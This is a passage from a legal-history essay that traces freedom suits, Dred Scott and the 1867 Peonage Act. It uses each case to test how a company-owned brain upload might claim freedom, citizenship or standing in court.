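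The court had already excused delays that an owner could not avoid, such as swollen rivers, serious illness and broken wagons. Rachael's lawyer replied that the army had ordered Stockton to be at the fort, but no law or order had required him to keep a slave there. Judge Mathias McGirk called this a complete answer. The court reversed the verdict against Rachael and ordered a new trial.

By then the rule was established in a state whose economy depended partly on slavery. Judges could apply it without condemning slavery, because they could say they were only holding an owner to the consequences of his own choice. An upload could benefit from the same reasoning if some country had already outlawed the ownership of uploads.

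### Grace James and the return to Antigua

An English judge had meanwhile ruled against a woman who returned to Antigua after living in England. Auchmuty's *The Slave, Grace (1827)* recounts that a Mrs. Allan brought Grace James from Antigua to England in 1822. James went back with her voluntarily the next year and lived as a free woman until she was publicly flogged for a trifling offense and learned that she was still a slave.

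To claim her freedom, James had to surrender herself to customs officers as contraband under the laws against the slave trade (Ganz, 2025, *Liberty in “Parenthesis”*). In 1825 an officer seized her on the ground that she had been illegally imported.

In the case of the slave Grace, Lord Stowell of the High Court of Admiralty accepted that she had been free in England. He ruled that England had no power to change the law of Antigua, so she became a slave again when she returned there. On this view, Mansfield's judgment had stopped the owner from using force in England but had not permanently changed anyone's status.

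James did not go back to her owners. When the case returned to court, Stowell had retired and the new judge was Sir Christopher Robinson, who had argued James's side as a lawyer. He refused to hand her over and instead awarded her owners damages for losing her. Because the owners were compensated, Auchmuty goes too far in writing in the Law Gazette that this "scotched forever" the idea of slaves as property. Stowell's rule also continued to affect others, including the writer Mary Prince, whom Ganz describes as effectively exiled in London because going home to the West Indies could have meant going back to slavery.

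### Northern courts and the meaning of Somerset

Two New England cases that look like the opposite of Stowell's ruling concerned a different stage of the journey. In *Commonwealth v. Aves* (Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court, 1836), a Mrs. Slater had brought a girl named Med to Boston on a visit and meant to take her back to New Orleans as a slave. Chief Justice Lemuel Shaw held that no Massachusetts law allowed anyone to detain Med or remove her by force.

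Shaw explained that people in Med's position became free "not so much because any alteration is made in their status", but because the state's law did not support holding them. He declined to rule on a slave who went home willingly, but suggested that such a person's condition would not change, citing the Grace James case. Shaw and Stowell therefore roughly agreed about voluntary return. Med kept her freedom because someone applied for habeas corpus before she left.

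Med was too young to consent to leaving. Her mother, as a slave, had no legal power to decide for her. Shaw put her in temporary custody so that a court could appoint a guardian. This is probably the most useful part of the case for protecting a paused upload, which also cannot consent to a transfer.

Another passage in Shaw's opinion would help the company. In response to the argument that an owner's property follows him everywhere, Shaw said this was true only of things that all nations treat as property. That excluded slaves, because only some local laws made them property. Almost all nations treat software as property, which supports the company's claim that it merely owns a file.

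*Jackson v. Bulloch* (1837), decided by the Supreme Court of Connecticut, depended much more on a statute's wording. James Bulloch of Georgia had kept Nancy Jackson in Connecticut for nearly two years. James Mars brought her habeas corpus petition as next friend, according to the opening of the report on OpenJurist. A 1774 law forbade bringing slaves into the colony "to be disposed of, left or sold". Bulloch said he had not left Jackson there, because he was staying too and intended to take her home. The majority read "left" as "suffered to remain" and freed her. Justice Bissell dissented, saying she would still be Bulloch's slave if she went back to Georgia.

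Connecticut had not yet abolished slavery completely. *Jackson v. Bulloch and the End of Slavery in Connecticut* reports that about 25 people were still enslaved there. The judges agreed that the state constitution did not free them, partly because its declaration of equality covered only parties to the "social compact," and slaves were not among them. A court that did not want to protect uploads could use that argument, since no upload took part in making any existing constitution.

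American judges also disagreed about Somerset. Shaw took it to mean that a master could not lawfully use force on a slave in a free state. Gelobter recounts that Ohio's supreme court went further in Anderson v. Poindexter (1856), holding that a man whose owner let him enter Ohio became free at once and stayed free after returning to Kentucky. Some southern courts rejected the premise that slavery needed positive law. In Chouteau v. Pierre, Missouri's judges pointed out that slavery had existed throughout the colonies even though no colonial statute had expressly authorized the enslavement of Africans. Shaw, like Mansfield, had avoided that objection by counting settled custom as positive law.

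### Missouri changes its mind

Dred Scott sued in St. Louis in 1846. His former master, an army surgeon named John Emerson, had held him at a military post in Illinois from 1834 to 1836 and then at Fort Snelling until 1838. Rachael's case seemed to decide his on those facts, and a jury found for him. The Supreme Court of Missouri reversed the verdict, two to one, in *Scott v. Emerson* (1852).

Judge William Scott, writing for the majority, relied on comity, the practice of one state's courts respecting another state's laws as a courtesy. A state could withhold that courtesy when the other state's law conflicted with its own policy. He called it "a humiliating spectacle" for a state's courts to confiscate the property of its own citizens at the command of foreign law. He also cited Grace James's case to show that even England did not protect a slave who went home.

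Judge Scott also argued that it was hard to know where to draw the line. If two days of work in Illinois could free someone, he asked, why not one day, or six hours? An owner who sent a slave across the border to look for stray cattle might lose him. This argument is weak against the actual rule, because Winny had excluded passing travelers and Rachael's case had listed the acceptable delays. Dred Scott had spent about four years on free soil.

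"Times now are not as they were," the judge wrote, openly blaming a "dark and fell spirit" that had since taken hold of people and states opposed to slavery. He said Missouri should do nothing to gratify that spirit. The Missouri State Archives' *Guide to African American History* attributes the reversal to proslavery judges elected to the court who wanted to align the state with the South.

Judge Gamble dissented. He seems to have been the same Gamble who argued the losing side in Rachael's case, which he now cited as settled law. He wrote that an owner who chose to live in Illinois freed his slave as surely as if he had signed a deed. He listed rulings from Kentucky, Virginia, Mississippi and Louisiana that recognized freedom gained elsewhere. Louisiana's courts had been so consistent that its legislature passed a law in 1846 to stop them, whereas in Missouri the judges changed the rule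 themselves.

The reversal shows that favorable case law can be undone. The rule "once free, always free" had lasted 28 years and decided many cases, but it depended on judges' willingness to respect a neighboring state's ban on slavery.

### One upload in two countries

Suppose the insurance company is based in a country that lets it own the claims handler's upload. For a year it runs the upload in a data center in a second country, which has banned owning uploads. It then copies the upload home and erases the foreign copy. The upload sues for its freedom in the company's home country.

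Under Winny, the upload should win. It became free abroad without needing a foreign judgment, and the company's rights did not revive when the file was brought back. A short stay during a power failure might be excused, like a delay at a swollen river, but a year of routine work would not. The company might say that foreign privacy law required it to process customers' records in that country. The upload could adapt the argument of Rachael's lawyer and reply that the law required the records to stay there but did not require the company to have an upload process them. The upload could also claim damages equal to the value of its labor.

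Under the Grace James ruling, the upload was free for the year and became property again on its return. But James went back voluntarily and the upload did not, and the company would have to address that difference. Stowell's reason, that England could not alter the law of Antigua, would seem to apply whether or not the person consented. Shaw's version is narrower because he wrote of a slave who "waives the protection" of free-state law, and an upload that the company copied while it was paused has not waived that protection.

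The upload also loses under Scott v. Emerson, but here the home court could respect the foreign ban and chooses not to because public policy at home favors owners. If that policy changed, a later court could use the same reasoning to free the upload.

The best chance would be an application like Med's, made in the second country before the company copies the file. Somerset's godparents had time to find a judge before his ship sailed, but a network transfer might take only hours and leave no visible sign. The second country would probably need a rule against exporting an upload without notice, because otherwise the upload could be gone before a writ arrived.

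### Copies, servers and children

In the example, the same upload goes abroad and comes back. The company could instead keep the original file at home, run a duplicate abroad for a year, bring back only the completed claims and delete the duplicate. It would then restart the original, which has never run on a foreign server and so has no foreign residence to plead. Winny's owner could not have kept a copy of her in Missouri while she worked for a year in Illinois.

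It is also unclear whether an upload resides where its server is. Gelobter finds that many courts, northern and southern, looked at the owner's domicile, or permanent home. By that test the upload never left, because the company remained based in its own country. In 1821 a Virginia court refused to free a man whose mother had worked at a sugar camp in Ohio, partly because her owner had shown no intention of settling her there.

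Missouri's older cases suit uploads better because the courts considered where the work took place. Judge Scott complained that in some of them, being hired out in Illinois for two days was enough to free a person. By contrast, LaGrange's owner lived in Illinois but employed him in Missouri, and occasional visits to the owner's house did not make him free. An upload arguably works wherever the processors run, although a company could divide the processing between two countries.

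Fixed time limits would be easier to apply but also easier to evade. Pennsylvania allowed visitors to keep slaves there for up to six months. In Butler v. Delaplaine (1821), the state's supreme court refused to add separate visits together, since that would have deterred southern families from spending their summers there. Under a similar rule, a company could avoid the limit by moving its uploads to a data center in another jurisdiction every five months.

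Freedom suits based on ancestry bear on the status of copies made after the year abroad. Slave states followed a rule, which Virginia adopted in 1662, that a child took its mother's status. The rule was meant to enlarge owners' property, but it could also free people. Lucy Ann Delaney won her suit in 1844, at fourteen, because her mother was free. According to The Griot Museum's *Unsung Heroes*, she later published the only first-person account of a freedom suit. In *Petition for Freedom Ann Joice 1799*, a Maryland man claimed freedom because an ancestor had once been in England. His lawyer argued that if she was once free, no later move could make her a slave.

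If copies inherit status as children did, every copy made after the upload became free is free, and earlier copies are not. The company would keep the records of when each copy was made. Plaintiffs also based claims on where they were born. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Menard v. Aspasia* (1831), Aspasia claimed freedom under the ordinance because she was born in Illinois after it was passed, though her mother had been born into slavery there. A similar argument would cover any copy that first ran in the second country, whatever the status of the file it came from.

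A copy is a poor match for a child, though. Delaney had not lived her mother's life, whereas a copy made after the year abroad remembers all of it. Instead of relying on inheritance, its lawyer might argue that the copy is the person who lived there and keeps the rights that person acquired. A backup made before the trip complicates this argument. If all the copies are one person, the backup is free as well, even though it was never abroad. If the copies are separate people, the returned copy may have acquired no rights through another copy's residence. Inheritance avoids both results by treating copies as distinct people whose status depends on when they were made.

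### What the court files add

Freedom suits continued in Missouri after Scott v. Emerson in 1852, though the Missouri State Archives says that very few people won after that date. Yet Kennington, in *River of Injustice*, found that St. Louis plaintiffs succeeded at higher rates in the 1840s and 1850s than in earlier decades, and credits the city's growing population of antislavery immigrants. Both accounts can be true because *Shifting Ground*, a paper on the same years, reports that changes in state law reduced the number of suits, so there could be few winners even if the success rate was high.

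The success rate may also have risen partly because the mix of people suing changed. After 1852, someone whose only argument was a stay in Illinois had little reason to go to court, while someone with a signed promise of freedom still did. This shift would raise the rate even if juries were no more sympathetic than before, but it would not explain the improvement in the 1840s, when the residence argument was still good law.

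The files record ordinary trials that nobody appealed, including those the plaintiffs lost, so they show a typical person's chances better than Winny's case does. But they cover only people who managed to sue. A plaintiff had to know that the law existed, get to a court and persuade a judge to allow the case, while living under the control of the person being sued. Owners could sell people south before any of that happened.

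Historians know the success rate of freedom suits in St. Louis because the court kept the papers, and *The Freedom Suits* describes the collection as one of the largest in the United States. A city with fewer surviving files may have had fewer suits or may have lost more of its records. St. Louis was also unusual because it lay directly across the river from a free state, so its success rate is weak evidence about a plantation county in Mississippi.

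Records of upload cases would have the same bias, probably in a stronger form. The first uploads to reach a court would be those that could talk to a sympathetic engineer. If an owner paused an upload before it could complain, there would be no court file.

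## Dred Scott and the refusal of a hearing

Missouri's courts tried Dred Scott's claim to freedom, and the state's Supreme Court rejected it in 1852. Scott then sued in a federal court in Missouri. In 1857 the U.S. Supreme Court held that no federal court should have heard his claim, because his ancestors were Africans who had been sold as slaves.

### The pleadings

Federal courts can hear only the kinds of case that the Constitution and Congress assign to them. Under diversity jurisdiction, they can hear disputes between citizens of different states. Scott therefore described himself as a citizen of Missouri and John Sandford, who now claimed to own him, as a citizen of New York. According to Howard's *Report of the Decision of the Supreme Court of the United States*, the suit took the form of an ordinary complaint that Sandford had assaulted Scott, his wife Harriet and their daughters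 Eliza and Lizzie.

Sandford replied in April 1854 with a plea in abatement, which objects to the court hearing the case without answering the complaint. He said Scott could not be a citizen of Missouri because he was "a negro of African descent" whose ancestors had come to the country as slaves. The suit was meant to settle whether Scott was a slave, but Sandford did not say in this plea that he was. He even said that only Missouri's own courts could hear any claim Scott had.

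Scott's lawyers demurred, accepting the facts in the plea but denying that those facts made him a noncitizen. The trial court agreed, so Sandford had to defend himself on the merits. He pleaded that Scott was his lawful property and that he had "gently laid his hands upon him", as an owner might. The two sides agreed on the facts, the judge told the jury that the law favored Sandford, and the jury found that the Scotts were slaves. According to *Brief of the Plaintiff*, filed for Scott in the Supreme Court, the trial court reasoned that Scott's return to Missouri had revived an ownership that was dormant while he lived in Illinois. The court also reasoned that other states did not have to enforce the Illinois ban on slavery because it was a penal law.

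Scott appealed, and the justices heard arguments twice. Chief Justice Roger Taney, writing for the majority, returned to the plea that Scott had defeated. He explained that a federal court's jurisdiction must appear on the record and that the parties cannot supply it by consent. The Court had applied this rule earlier in Capron v. Van Noorden, where a plaintiff who had lost escaped the judgment because his own complaint had failed to show jurisdiction. Taney held that Scott was not a citizen, reversed the judgment for Sandford and ordered the trial court to dismiss the suit. The reversal formally removed the verdict that Scott was a slave but did not help him.

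In Taney's view, Scott did not belong to the class of people who could use this particular route into federal court. Modern accounts often say instead that the Court denied him standing. *Excerpts from Chief Justice Taney's Decision in Scott v. Sanford*, for example, frames the issue as whether he had "the legal standing to bring the case". In today's law, standing means roughly that the defendant has caused the plaintiff an injury that a court can remedy. Scott plainly had such an injury, since Sandford agreed that he had imprisoned the whole family and claimed a right to do it. Scott also had the capacity to sue, and had already done so in Missouri.

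Taney could have asked only whether Scott could sue in federal court, since federal courts already heard corporations' suits without treating corporations as citizens for other purposes. He instead asked whether a descendant of slaves could belong to the American political community at all.

### Taney's argument

Taney began by equating "citizens" with "the people of the United States", the body that holds sovereign power. In his view, a state could give anyone the rights of a citizen within its own borders, but it could not add members to the national community created by the Constitution. That community consisted of the people whom the states recognized as citizens when they adopted the Constitution, their descendants, and anyone who joined later under its rules. Scott's claim to citizenship therefore depended on whom the states had recognized as citizens at the founding.

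Taney relied heavily on discriminatory statutes as evidence. Under a Maryland law of 1717, most free Black people who married a white person became slaves for life. A Massachusetts law of 1705 ordered a whipping for any Black person who struck a white Christian, and a £50 fine for anyone who conducted a mixed marriage. Massachusetts banned such marriages again in 1786 and again in 1836, long after slavery had ended there. Taney inferred that white people at the founding uniformly believed Black people "had no rights which the white man was bound to respect". He presented this as a report of past opinion, but then treated it as the meaning of the Constitution.

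Taney admitted that the Declaration of Independence's words about equality "would seem to embrace the whole human family". But he said the signers could not have meant them that way, because men of their honor would not have asserted principles that their own conduct contradicted. He also read two clauses of the Constitution as referring specifically to Black people and treating them as property. One let the states import slaves until 1808, and the other required the return of runaways.

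Taney's last step was to rule out any later correction by judges. He wrote that no change in public opinion could give the Constitution's words a more generous meaning than they had when the states adopted them. If the result was unjust, he said, the people could amend the Constitution. Only existing members of the community could then provide a remedy, and they had no obligation to consult the people they had excluded.

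Some of Taney's evidence counts against him. The Massachusetts law of 1705 required justices to convict an "offender" before the whipping. It therefore treated Black people, enslaved or free, as persons who could understand a rule and answer for breaking it, unlike livestock. The official summary in *Dred Scott v. Sandford* describes the Constitution's two clauses as dealing with "persons" whom it was lawful to trade as property, so the law could evidently treat someone as both a person and property.

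In 1772 James Somerset's lawyer argued that a man subject to England's penalties had a right to the protection of its laws. Taney used a statute that punished Black people as proof that they had no such right. If a legislature made uploads answerable for their own crimes, the uploads' lawyers would have a good argument for legal protection, but a hostile court could cite the same law as a mark of inferior status.

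### The dissents

*The Dissent of Justices Benjamin Curtis and John McLean* argues that the trial court was right to hear Scott. Curtis accepted much of Taney's framework. He agreed that the plea was properly before the Court, because Sandford had been forced to go on to the merits and had never given up his objection. He also agreed that one should ask who the citizens were when the states adopted the Constitution, but he looked at different evidence.

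In New Hampshire, Massachusetts, New York, New Jersey and North Carolina, free native-born Black men could vote on the same terms as white men. Some of them had doubtless voted on whether to adopt the Constitution. Curtis wrote that it would be strange if the Constitution took citizenship away from some of the people who had established it. He also had much better evidence of intent than Taney's statutes. In June 1778, while Congress debated the Articles of Confederation, South Carolina's delegates moved to limit the privileges of citizenship to "white" inhabitants. Two states voted for the change, eight voted against it, and one was divided.

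Curtis did not dispute that the law discriminated, but he argued that discrimination did not show who was a citizen. Women, children and people under guardianship could not vote, yet everyone accepted that they were citizens. A 1792 militia law called up "every free, able-bodied, white male citizen", but that wording no more implied that all citizens were white than that all were able-bodied.

This answer is convincing, because Taney had said that nobody at the founding disputed the exclusion, and the fact that Black men voted in five states refutes that. But Curtis's position was narrower than his reputation suggests. He left each state to decide which of the people born there were its citizens, and accepted that in some states free Black people were not. He held that Sandford had to state facts inconsistent with Scott's citizenship and that African descent and enslaved ancestors were not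 such facts, but he did not find that Scott was a citizen.

John McLean more bluntly dismissed the argument that a Black citizen would not be an agreeable member of society as "more a matter of taste than of law". He added that the United States had recently made citizens of people of many colors by its treaty with Mexico, so it was in no position to be fastidious. As Gelobter recounts, McLean also relied on Somerset for the principle that slavery exists only where local law supports it, and that other places recognize it, if at all, as a courtesy.

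### The territories

After deciding that the trial court had no jurisdiction, Taney went on to consider whether Scott was free. Scott relied on his two years in Illinois and his time at Fort Snelling, where Congress had prohibited slavery through the Missouri Compromise of 1820. The fort mattered more to his family's claim to freedom than to his own, because the agreed facts did not place Harriet in Illinois.

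Taney held that the act was void. He said the clause letting Congress make rules for federal territory applied only to land the country had held when the Constitution was written. Congress could govern land acquired later until it became a state, but had no more power over a citizen's property there than anywhere else. Teaching American History's *Dred Scott v. Sandford* reprints his statement that the right to own slaves was "distinctly and expressly affirmed in the Constitution". He held that Congress could not treat that property as inferior to any other kind. He also held that Scott's status after returning from Illinois depended on Missouri law, and Missouri's highest court had already ruled on it.

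An insurance company that owned an upload could use Taney's reasoning in Dred Scott. Chief Justice Shaw had held in Massachusetts that slaves were property only where local law made them so, but Taney treated slave ownership as an ordinary property right that the national government had to protect. If an upload is property like any other, the company could argue that a ban on owning one deprives it of constitutionally protected property. The Thirteenth Amendment would defeat that argument only if it covers uploads.

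Curtis objected that the Court should not have addressed the territories at all. The Court had ruled that the suit must be dismissed because Scott was not a citizen, and nothing about the territories could affect that ruling. Curtis would not treat an opinion as binding if it concerned a question not properly before a court.

Taney replied, according to the official summary, that the Court corrected several errors in one case as a daily practice, and that the question of freedom was a second ground for the same result. If Scott was still a slave, he was not a citizen on anyone's view. That argument had some force, but Curtis found an answer in the majority's own opinion. In an earlier case, Legrand v. Darnall, the Court had decided a land dispute involving a man born a slave. The majority explained this away by saying that the man's birth had come out too late in the pleadings for anyone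 to challenge his right to be in court. Curtis agreed, and pointed out that the same rule barred the majority from using facts that emerged only after Sandford's plea. He asked why the rule should bind the parties and not the judges. Curtis had the stronger argument, but it did not change the result.

### How the ruling was undone

In June 1862, during the Civil War, Congress defied the ruling on the territories by prohibiting slavery in them. The ruling on citizenship came up the same year, when a government cutter detained the schooner Elizabeth and Margaret at South Amboy, New Jersey, because its captain was Black and only citizens could command American vessels. The Treasury secretary, Salmon Chase, asked the attorney general, Edward Bates, whether Black men could be citizens.

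In *Opinion of Attorney General Bates on Citizenship*, dated November 29, Bates wrote that he had searched the law books and court records for a clear definition of a US citizen and found none. He thought people had confused citizenship with the privileges that some citizens enjoy. He noted that most citizens in every district, including all women and children, could not vote, yet "the child in the cradle and its father in the Senate are equally citizens". He knew of no American law that created a class between citizens and foreigners. He concluded that a free man of color born in the United States was a citizen and could be master of a ship if otherwise qualified.

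An attorney general cannot overrule the Supreme Court. The Thirteenth Amendment, ratified in December 1865, ended slavery everywhere under American jurisdiction, which removed the basis of the ruling on the territories, but it did not mention citizenship. In 1866, Congress passed a Civil Rights Act that granted citizenship to everyone born in the country except subjects of a foreign power and Native Americans who did not pay taxes. Opponents objected that a statute could not set aside the Court's reading of the Constitution. Congress therefore put the rule into the Fourteenth Amendment, which the states ratified in July 1868.

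The Supreme Court retold this history in *Trump v. Barbara*, decided on June 30, 2026, which held that children born in the United States are citizens even if their parents are there unlawfully or temporarily. Chief Justice John Roberts called *Dred Scott* "odious" and wrote that it had made citizenship depend on blood instead of birthplace. He said the people eventually overruled the Court, and he named Antietam, Gettysburg and Chancellorsville among the battles it took. Without the war, it is hard to see how either amendment would have been ratified, since ratification requires three quarters of the states and nearly half had slavery in 1857.

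### Turning an upload away

Suppose the insurance company's upload sues for false imprisonment, and the company moves to dismiss, arguing that an upload cannot be a party. The judge can grant the motion without considering whether the upload is conscious or whether the company mistreats it. In Scott's case, the parties agreed that he had been imprisoned, but the Court could rule on his citizenship without considering whether the imprisonment was cruel. A modern judge might find this approach attractive for respectable reasons, since the science of consciousness is unsettled and a ruling on who may sue looks more modest than a ruling on what a mind is.

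Taney's argument from the founders would need some changes to apply to uploads. He claimed that the founders meant to exclude Black Americans, which Curtis refuted with the voting laws and the 1778 debate. He also claimed that Black Americans "were not even in the minds of the framers" when they granted rights to citizens. Nobody could show that the people who ratified the Fourteenth Amendment meant to exclude uploads, but they certainly did not have uploads in mind, and no upload voted on ratification. A judge who thinks a text protects only those its drafters had in mind would find an upload's case easier to dismiss than Scott's.

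Roberts's opinion gives the upload a partial answer. The government wanted to limit birthright citizenship by the parents' legal status, and he replied that the clause contains no such limit. On that approach, a group is not excluded just because the drafters didn't think of it. But the clause does contain the word "born", which counts against the upload.

Of the defects the company could allege, lack of citizenship, the ground on which Scott lost, would harm an upload's case least today, because it rules out only diversity jurisdiction. A next friend could not fix that defect, since the citizenship that counts is still the upload's. But habeas corpus does not require citizenship, federal courts can hear a Thirteenth Amendment claim because it arises under federal law, and state courts remain open. Scott had fewer choices because Congress did not give federal trial courts general jurisdiction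 over federal questions until 1875.

Suppose a future scanner left the claims handler alive. As a citizen of her state, she could sue the company under diversity jurisdiction for wrongs it did to her, such as using the scan in ways she never agreed to. If she sued over the upload's confinement, the company would reply that she is not the one confined, which would be a true objection to standing.

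The lack of legal personhood is a far more serious problem. If the upload cannot hold rights, a next friend has nobody to represent. Courts have rejected suits brought on behalf of animals on this ground, and some legislatures have passed statutes denying personhood to AI. The living handler's own personhood does not extend to the upload. She might argue that her memories are hers and that the company may not run them without her permission. But if she won, control of the upload would pass from the company to her, and the upload would still not be free.

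A next friend sues on behalf of someone who has rights but cannot conduct a lawsuit, usually because of age or mental disability. In Trump v. Barbara, several parents sued in their children's names, and the case could be heard even though the children could not instruct a lawyer. An upload that a company has paused is in much the same position as those children. If the person it was copied from is alive, shares its memories and knows its wishes, she might be the best next friend available, unless taking a share of the profits has given her a conflict of interest.

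A lawyer for an upload should therefore try to find out which defect the judge sees, and ask that any dismissal name it. A dismissal for lack of jurisdiction is not supposed to decide the merits. Scott's state case was still open, because the Missouri court had postponed it until the federal case was decided. But Taney announced that Scott was a slave under Missouri law, which left the state court little to decide.

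### Keeping a citizenship

If the claims handler was born in Ohio, her upload might tell the court that it was a citizen before the scan and remembers being one. It would be asking who took its citizenship away, rather than asking to become a citizen.

This argument avoids most of what Taney said, because he was concerned that states might add new members to the national community. Curtis found nothing in the Constitution that deprived existing citizens of their citizenship, or that let Congress take it from people born in a state that recognized them as citizens. Bates put it most strongly, writing that someone who is "once a citizen" is "always a citizen" unless they choose otherwise, and that infancy, madness and crime cannot end citizenship. By that reasoning, perhaps moving to different hardware would not end it.

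But Bates also wrote that citizens by birth remain so "during their natural lives". The handler died before the company scanned her brain. Her state presumably issued a death certificate, and her heirs inherited. A court would have to say that she had died for purposes of inheritance but survived for purposes of citizenship. If she had lived, it would have to say that one citizen had become two. A company could then make a thousand citizens in an afternoon, which looks very much like adding members to the community.

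Curtis faced a smaller version of this objection. Critics said that if free Black people could be citizens, any master could create a citizen by freeing a slave. He replied that the state controlled whether masters could free slaves and what status the freed person had. Similarly, a legislature could regulate copying, or provide that only one copy keeps the original's citizenship. Separating citizenship from voting, as Bates did, would also make the objection less serious, because a thousand copies could be citizens without all being able to vote.

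Claiming continuity also has drawbacks. If the upload is the handler for purposes of citizenship, it is hard to deny that the upload signed the handler's contract with the insurance company. Its lawyer could no longer say that it has agreed to nothing since it began to exist, and would instead have to make the respectable Thirteenth Amendment argument that nobody can sign away their liberty. Claiming continuity is also useless to an upload made by blending several people's scans, and the upload of a foreigner would have no American citizenship to keep.

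Dred Scott shows another way the argument from prior status could fail. By 1857, free Black men in Massachusetts had voted as citizens for more than seventy years, so they had as strong a claim as anyone to keep an existing status. Taney said that they had never been citizens in the sense the Constitution used the word. A court could similarly say that the handler was a citizen but that the upload was never the handler. The argument works only if the judge already accepts that the upload is the same person, and the company would spend most of its effort disputing that.

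### Eleven years

Taney wrote that the justice of excluding Black Americans was a matter for lawmakers, not the Court, yet he struck down a law that Congress had passed 37 years earlier. Six other justices sided with him. Teaching American History suggests that he hoped to settle the political conflict over slavery, and notes that he inflamed it. A court can refuse a hearing without being cautious. Lord Mansfield, who dreaded the consequences of freeing Somerset, answered only the question before him. Taney could have justified stopping after a few pages on jurisdiction, but he went on to rule against the law.

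The ruling on citizenship was law for eleven years, though the executive branch had abandoned it after five. That is short for a constitutional decision by the highest court, but it is a misleading guide to how soon such refusals end, because ending this one took a war that the states that most supported it started and lost. Black Americans also had allies who could vote, and in several states they could vote themselves. Uploads would have neither advantage, and nobody is likely to go to war for them.

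A refusal might be easier to reverse in one respect. If a court held only that existing law does not make uploads legal persons, a legislature could make them persons by ordinary statute, as it does for corporations. But if the court said, as Taney did, that the Constitution excludes them, opponents of the statute could raise the same objection that opponents raised in 1866.

Neither route would have been quick enough for Scott. A new owner freed him less than three months after the ruling, and he died in 1858, ten years before the Fourteenth Amendment. An upload could wait much longer if the company kept its file.

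## The Peonage Act of 1867 and its prosecutions

Peonage was common in the American Southwest for much of the nineteenth century. Unlike Dred Scott, the peons of New Mexico were citizens, and an otherwise qualified peon could vote, sit in the territorial legislature or represent the territory in Congress. But peons who owed their masters money could not leave their service.

### Debtors and captives

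*How New Mexico's "Peons" Became Enslaved to Debt* (Kiser, 2017) traces many of the debts to small loans for food or shelter, and others to the high fees that priests charged for weddings, baptisms and funerals. Masters manipulated the interest so that peons could never repay the full amount. Masters and peons shared a nationality, a language and a religion, and differed mainly in who owned land. The United States took over the region and its peonage system in 1846.

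In *Jaremillo v. Romero* (1857), a decision of the territory's supreme court, Judge Kirby Benedict described how peonage worked. Peons earned between one and six dollars a month. They could end their service by paying the debt, or a new employer could pay it and take over their labor. If they left without paying, the master pursued them, and local magistrates helped bring them back.

In that case, José de la Cruz Romero claimed that his servant Mariana Jaremillo had left owing him $51.75. A justice of the peace ordered her to pay or to work for 26 months, which valued her labor at about two dollars a month. On appeal, a district court ordered her to pay $56.21 and costs or serve Romero as a peon until she paid. The territory's supreme court reversed that judgment because Romero's only evidence was two papers that local officials had issued at his request, without hearing from her. Benedict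 suspected that the debt was really her father's.

The legislature had strengthened the masters' position a few years earlier. An 1851 statute enforced labor contracts that people made by "their own free and voluntary will" and bound servants who could not repay their debts. An 1852 statute required servants to finish the agreed term even if they owed nothing. If they refused to work and could not pay a debt, a court could have the sheriff hire them out to the highest bidder.

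New Mexicans also held Native Americans, mostly women and children, whom they had captured or bought, without any debt or contract to justify it. In testimony to a congressional committee, reprinted in *Government Inquiry into Condition of Indians*, Benedict reported estimates of 1,500 to more than 3,000 captives and said that a healthy, intelligent girl of eight might cost $400. The buyers relied on custom. Benedict knew of no law that let anyone own a Navajo, "any more than property can be recognized in the freest white man".

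Benedict had ruled that way twice. In 1855 a wealthy woman sought habeas corpus to recover a twelve-year-old Navajo girl she had held for nearly seven years, and in 1862 an old man sought it to recover a woman who had served him for many years. Benedict declared both captives free, and neither owner appealed. He said that the courts were open to captives too, but that their circumstances kept them from even thinking of asking for help.

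### Why masters said it was not slavery

After the Thirteenth Amendment took effect in 1865, masters argued that peons had entered their service voluntarily, so the ban on involuntary servitude did not apply to them. Shortridge (2018), in *The Abolition of Debt Peonage Slavery in New Mexico Territory, Part 2*, reports that President Andrew Johnson ordered officials to suppress peonage anyway, with little effect. The army was busy fighting, and few peons spoke enough English or had enough money to challenge a master in court. In January 1867 the territory's supreme court ruled in Heredia v. García that peonage was involuntary servitude, but this did not help much either.

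The masters' argument had some basis. Peons earned wages and kept their political rights, and local law required their consent. Some were doubtless glad of the loan. But the masters considered only a peon's initial agreement to work and ignored what happened if he later tried to stop.

Owners could not point to any agreement with the captives. They relied on long practice, and some treated their captives almost as members of the family. By custom, the captives' children were free and grew up with the rights of citizens. The owners also had allies in government. Benedict had seen captives attending the governor's family, and he presumed that all but one of the government's Indian agents had them too. Another judge had told him about selling a woman before a journey east.

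### The wording of the Act

On January 3, 1867, Senator Charles Sumner presented a report that US Army personnel were helping to hold Mexicans and captured Native Americans as peons in New Mexico. Soifer, in *Federal Protection, Paternalism, and the Virtually Forgotten Prohibition of Voluntary Peonage*, writes that the debates in both houses showed that Congress meant to protect many more people than former slaves. Congress passed the Peonage Act easily on March 2, the same day it put most of the defeated South under military rule.

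The first section of the U.S. Congress's *An Act to abolish and forever prohibit the System of Peonage* outlawed holding "any person to service or labor under the system known as peonage" in New Mexico and everywhere else in the country. It voided every law or "usage" that directly or indirectly maintained "the voluntary or involuntary service or labor of any persons as peons", whether to pay a debt "or otherwise". Anyone who held a person in peonage, arrested or returned a person to it, or helped to do so faced a fine of $1,000 to $5,000, one to five years in prison, or both. The second section required all military and civil officials in New Mexico to help enforce the ban. A soldier who obstructed enforcement could be dismissed and barred from any other government post.

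Lord Mansfield's ruling in Somerset had left a gap for old custom. Congress closed it in the Peonage Act by voiding usages, however old, as well as laws.

The word "voluntary" is harder to interpret. Soifer argues that Congress deliberately went beyond the Thirteenth Amendment, which bans only involuntary servitude, to protect people who seemed to have consented. Justice David Brewer wrote for the U.S. Supreme Court in 1905 that "voluntary" and "involuntary" described only how peonage began. Some debtors agreed to it and the law forced it on others, but none of them could stop working. A debtor who could quit at any time, risking only a suit for damages, was not a peon.

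Brewer's reading fits the history better, because masters in New Mexico claimed that consent at the start made all the later work voluntary. It also avoids the odd result that a carpenter could not repay a loan by building the lender a porch, which would follow if Congress had banned people from freely choosing to work off debts.

### Few prosecutions

A federal commissioner named Griffin searched New Mexico for captives and peons. According to Reséndez's *The Other Slavery*, Griffin freed 291 Native captives and 60 peons, but most of the accused owners faced no consequences. An 1868 archive file, *Indian Slave Cases*, contains evidence for a grand jury in the Taos area, including the names of captives and owners, so the authorities often knew whom to charge. But a grand jury had to approve the charges, and Reséndez explains that the jurors had peons themselves or had relatives and friends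 who did. Few peons invoked the Act, and even fewer masters were prosecuted.

The Act also fit the captives poorly because they were not working off a debt. In 1868 Congress passed a separate resolution authorizing General William Sherman to use any reasonable means to recover Navajo women and children from bondage.

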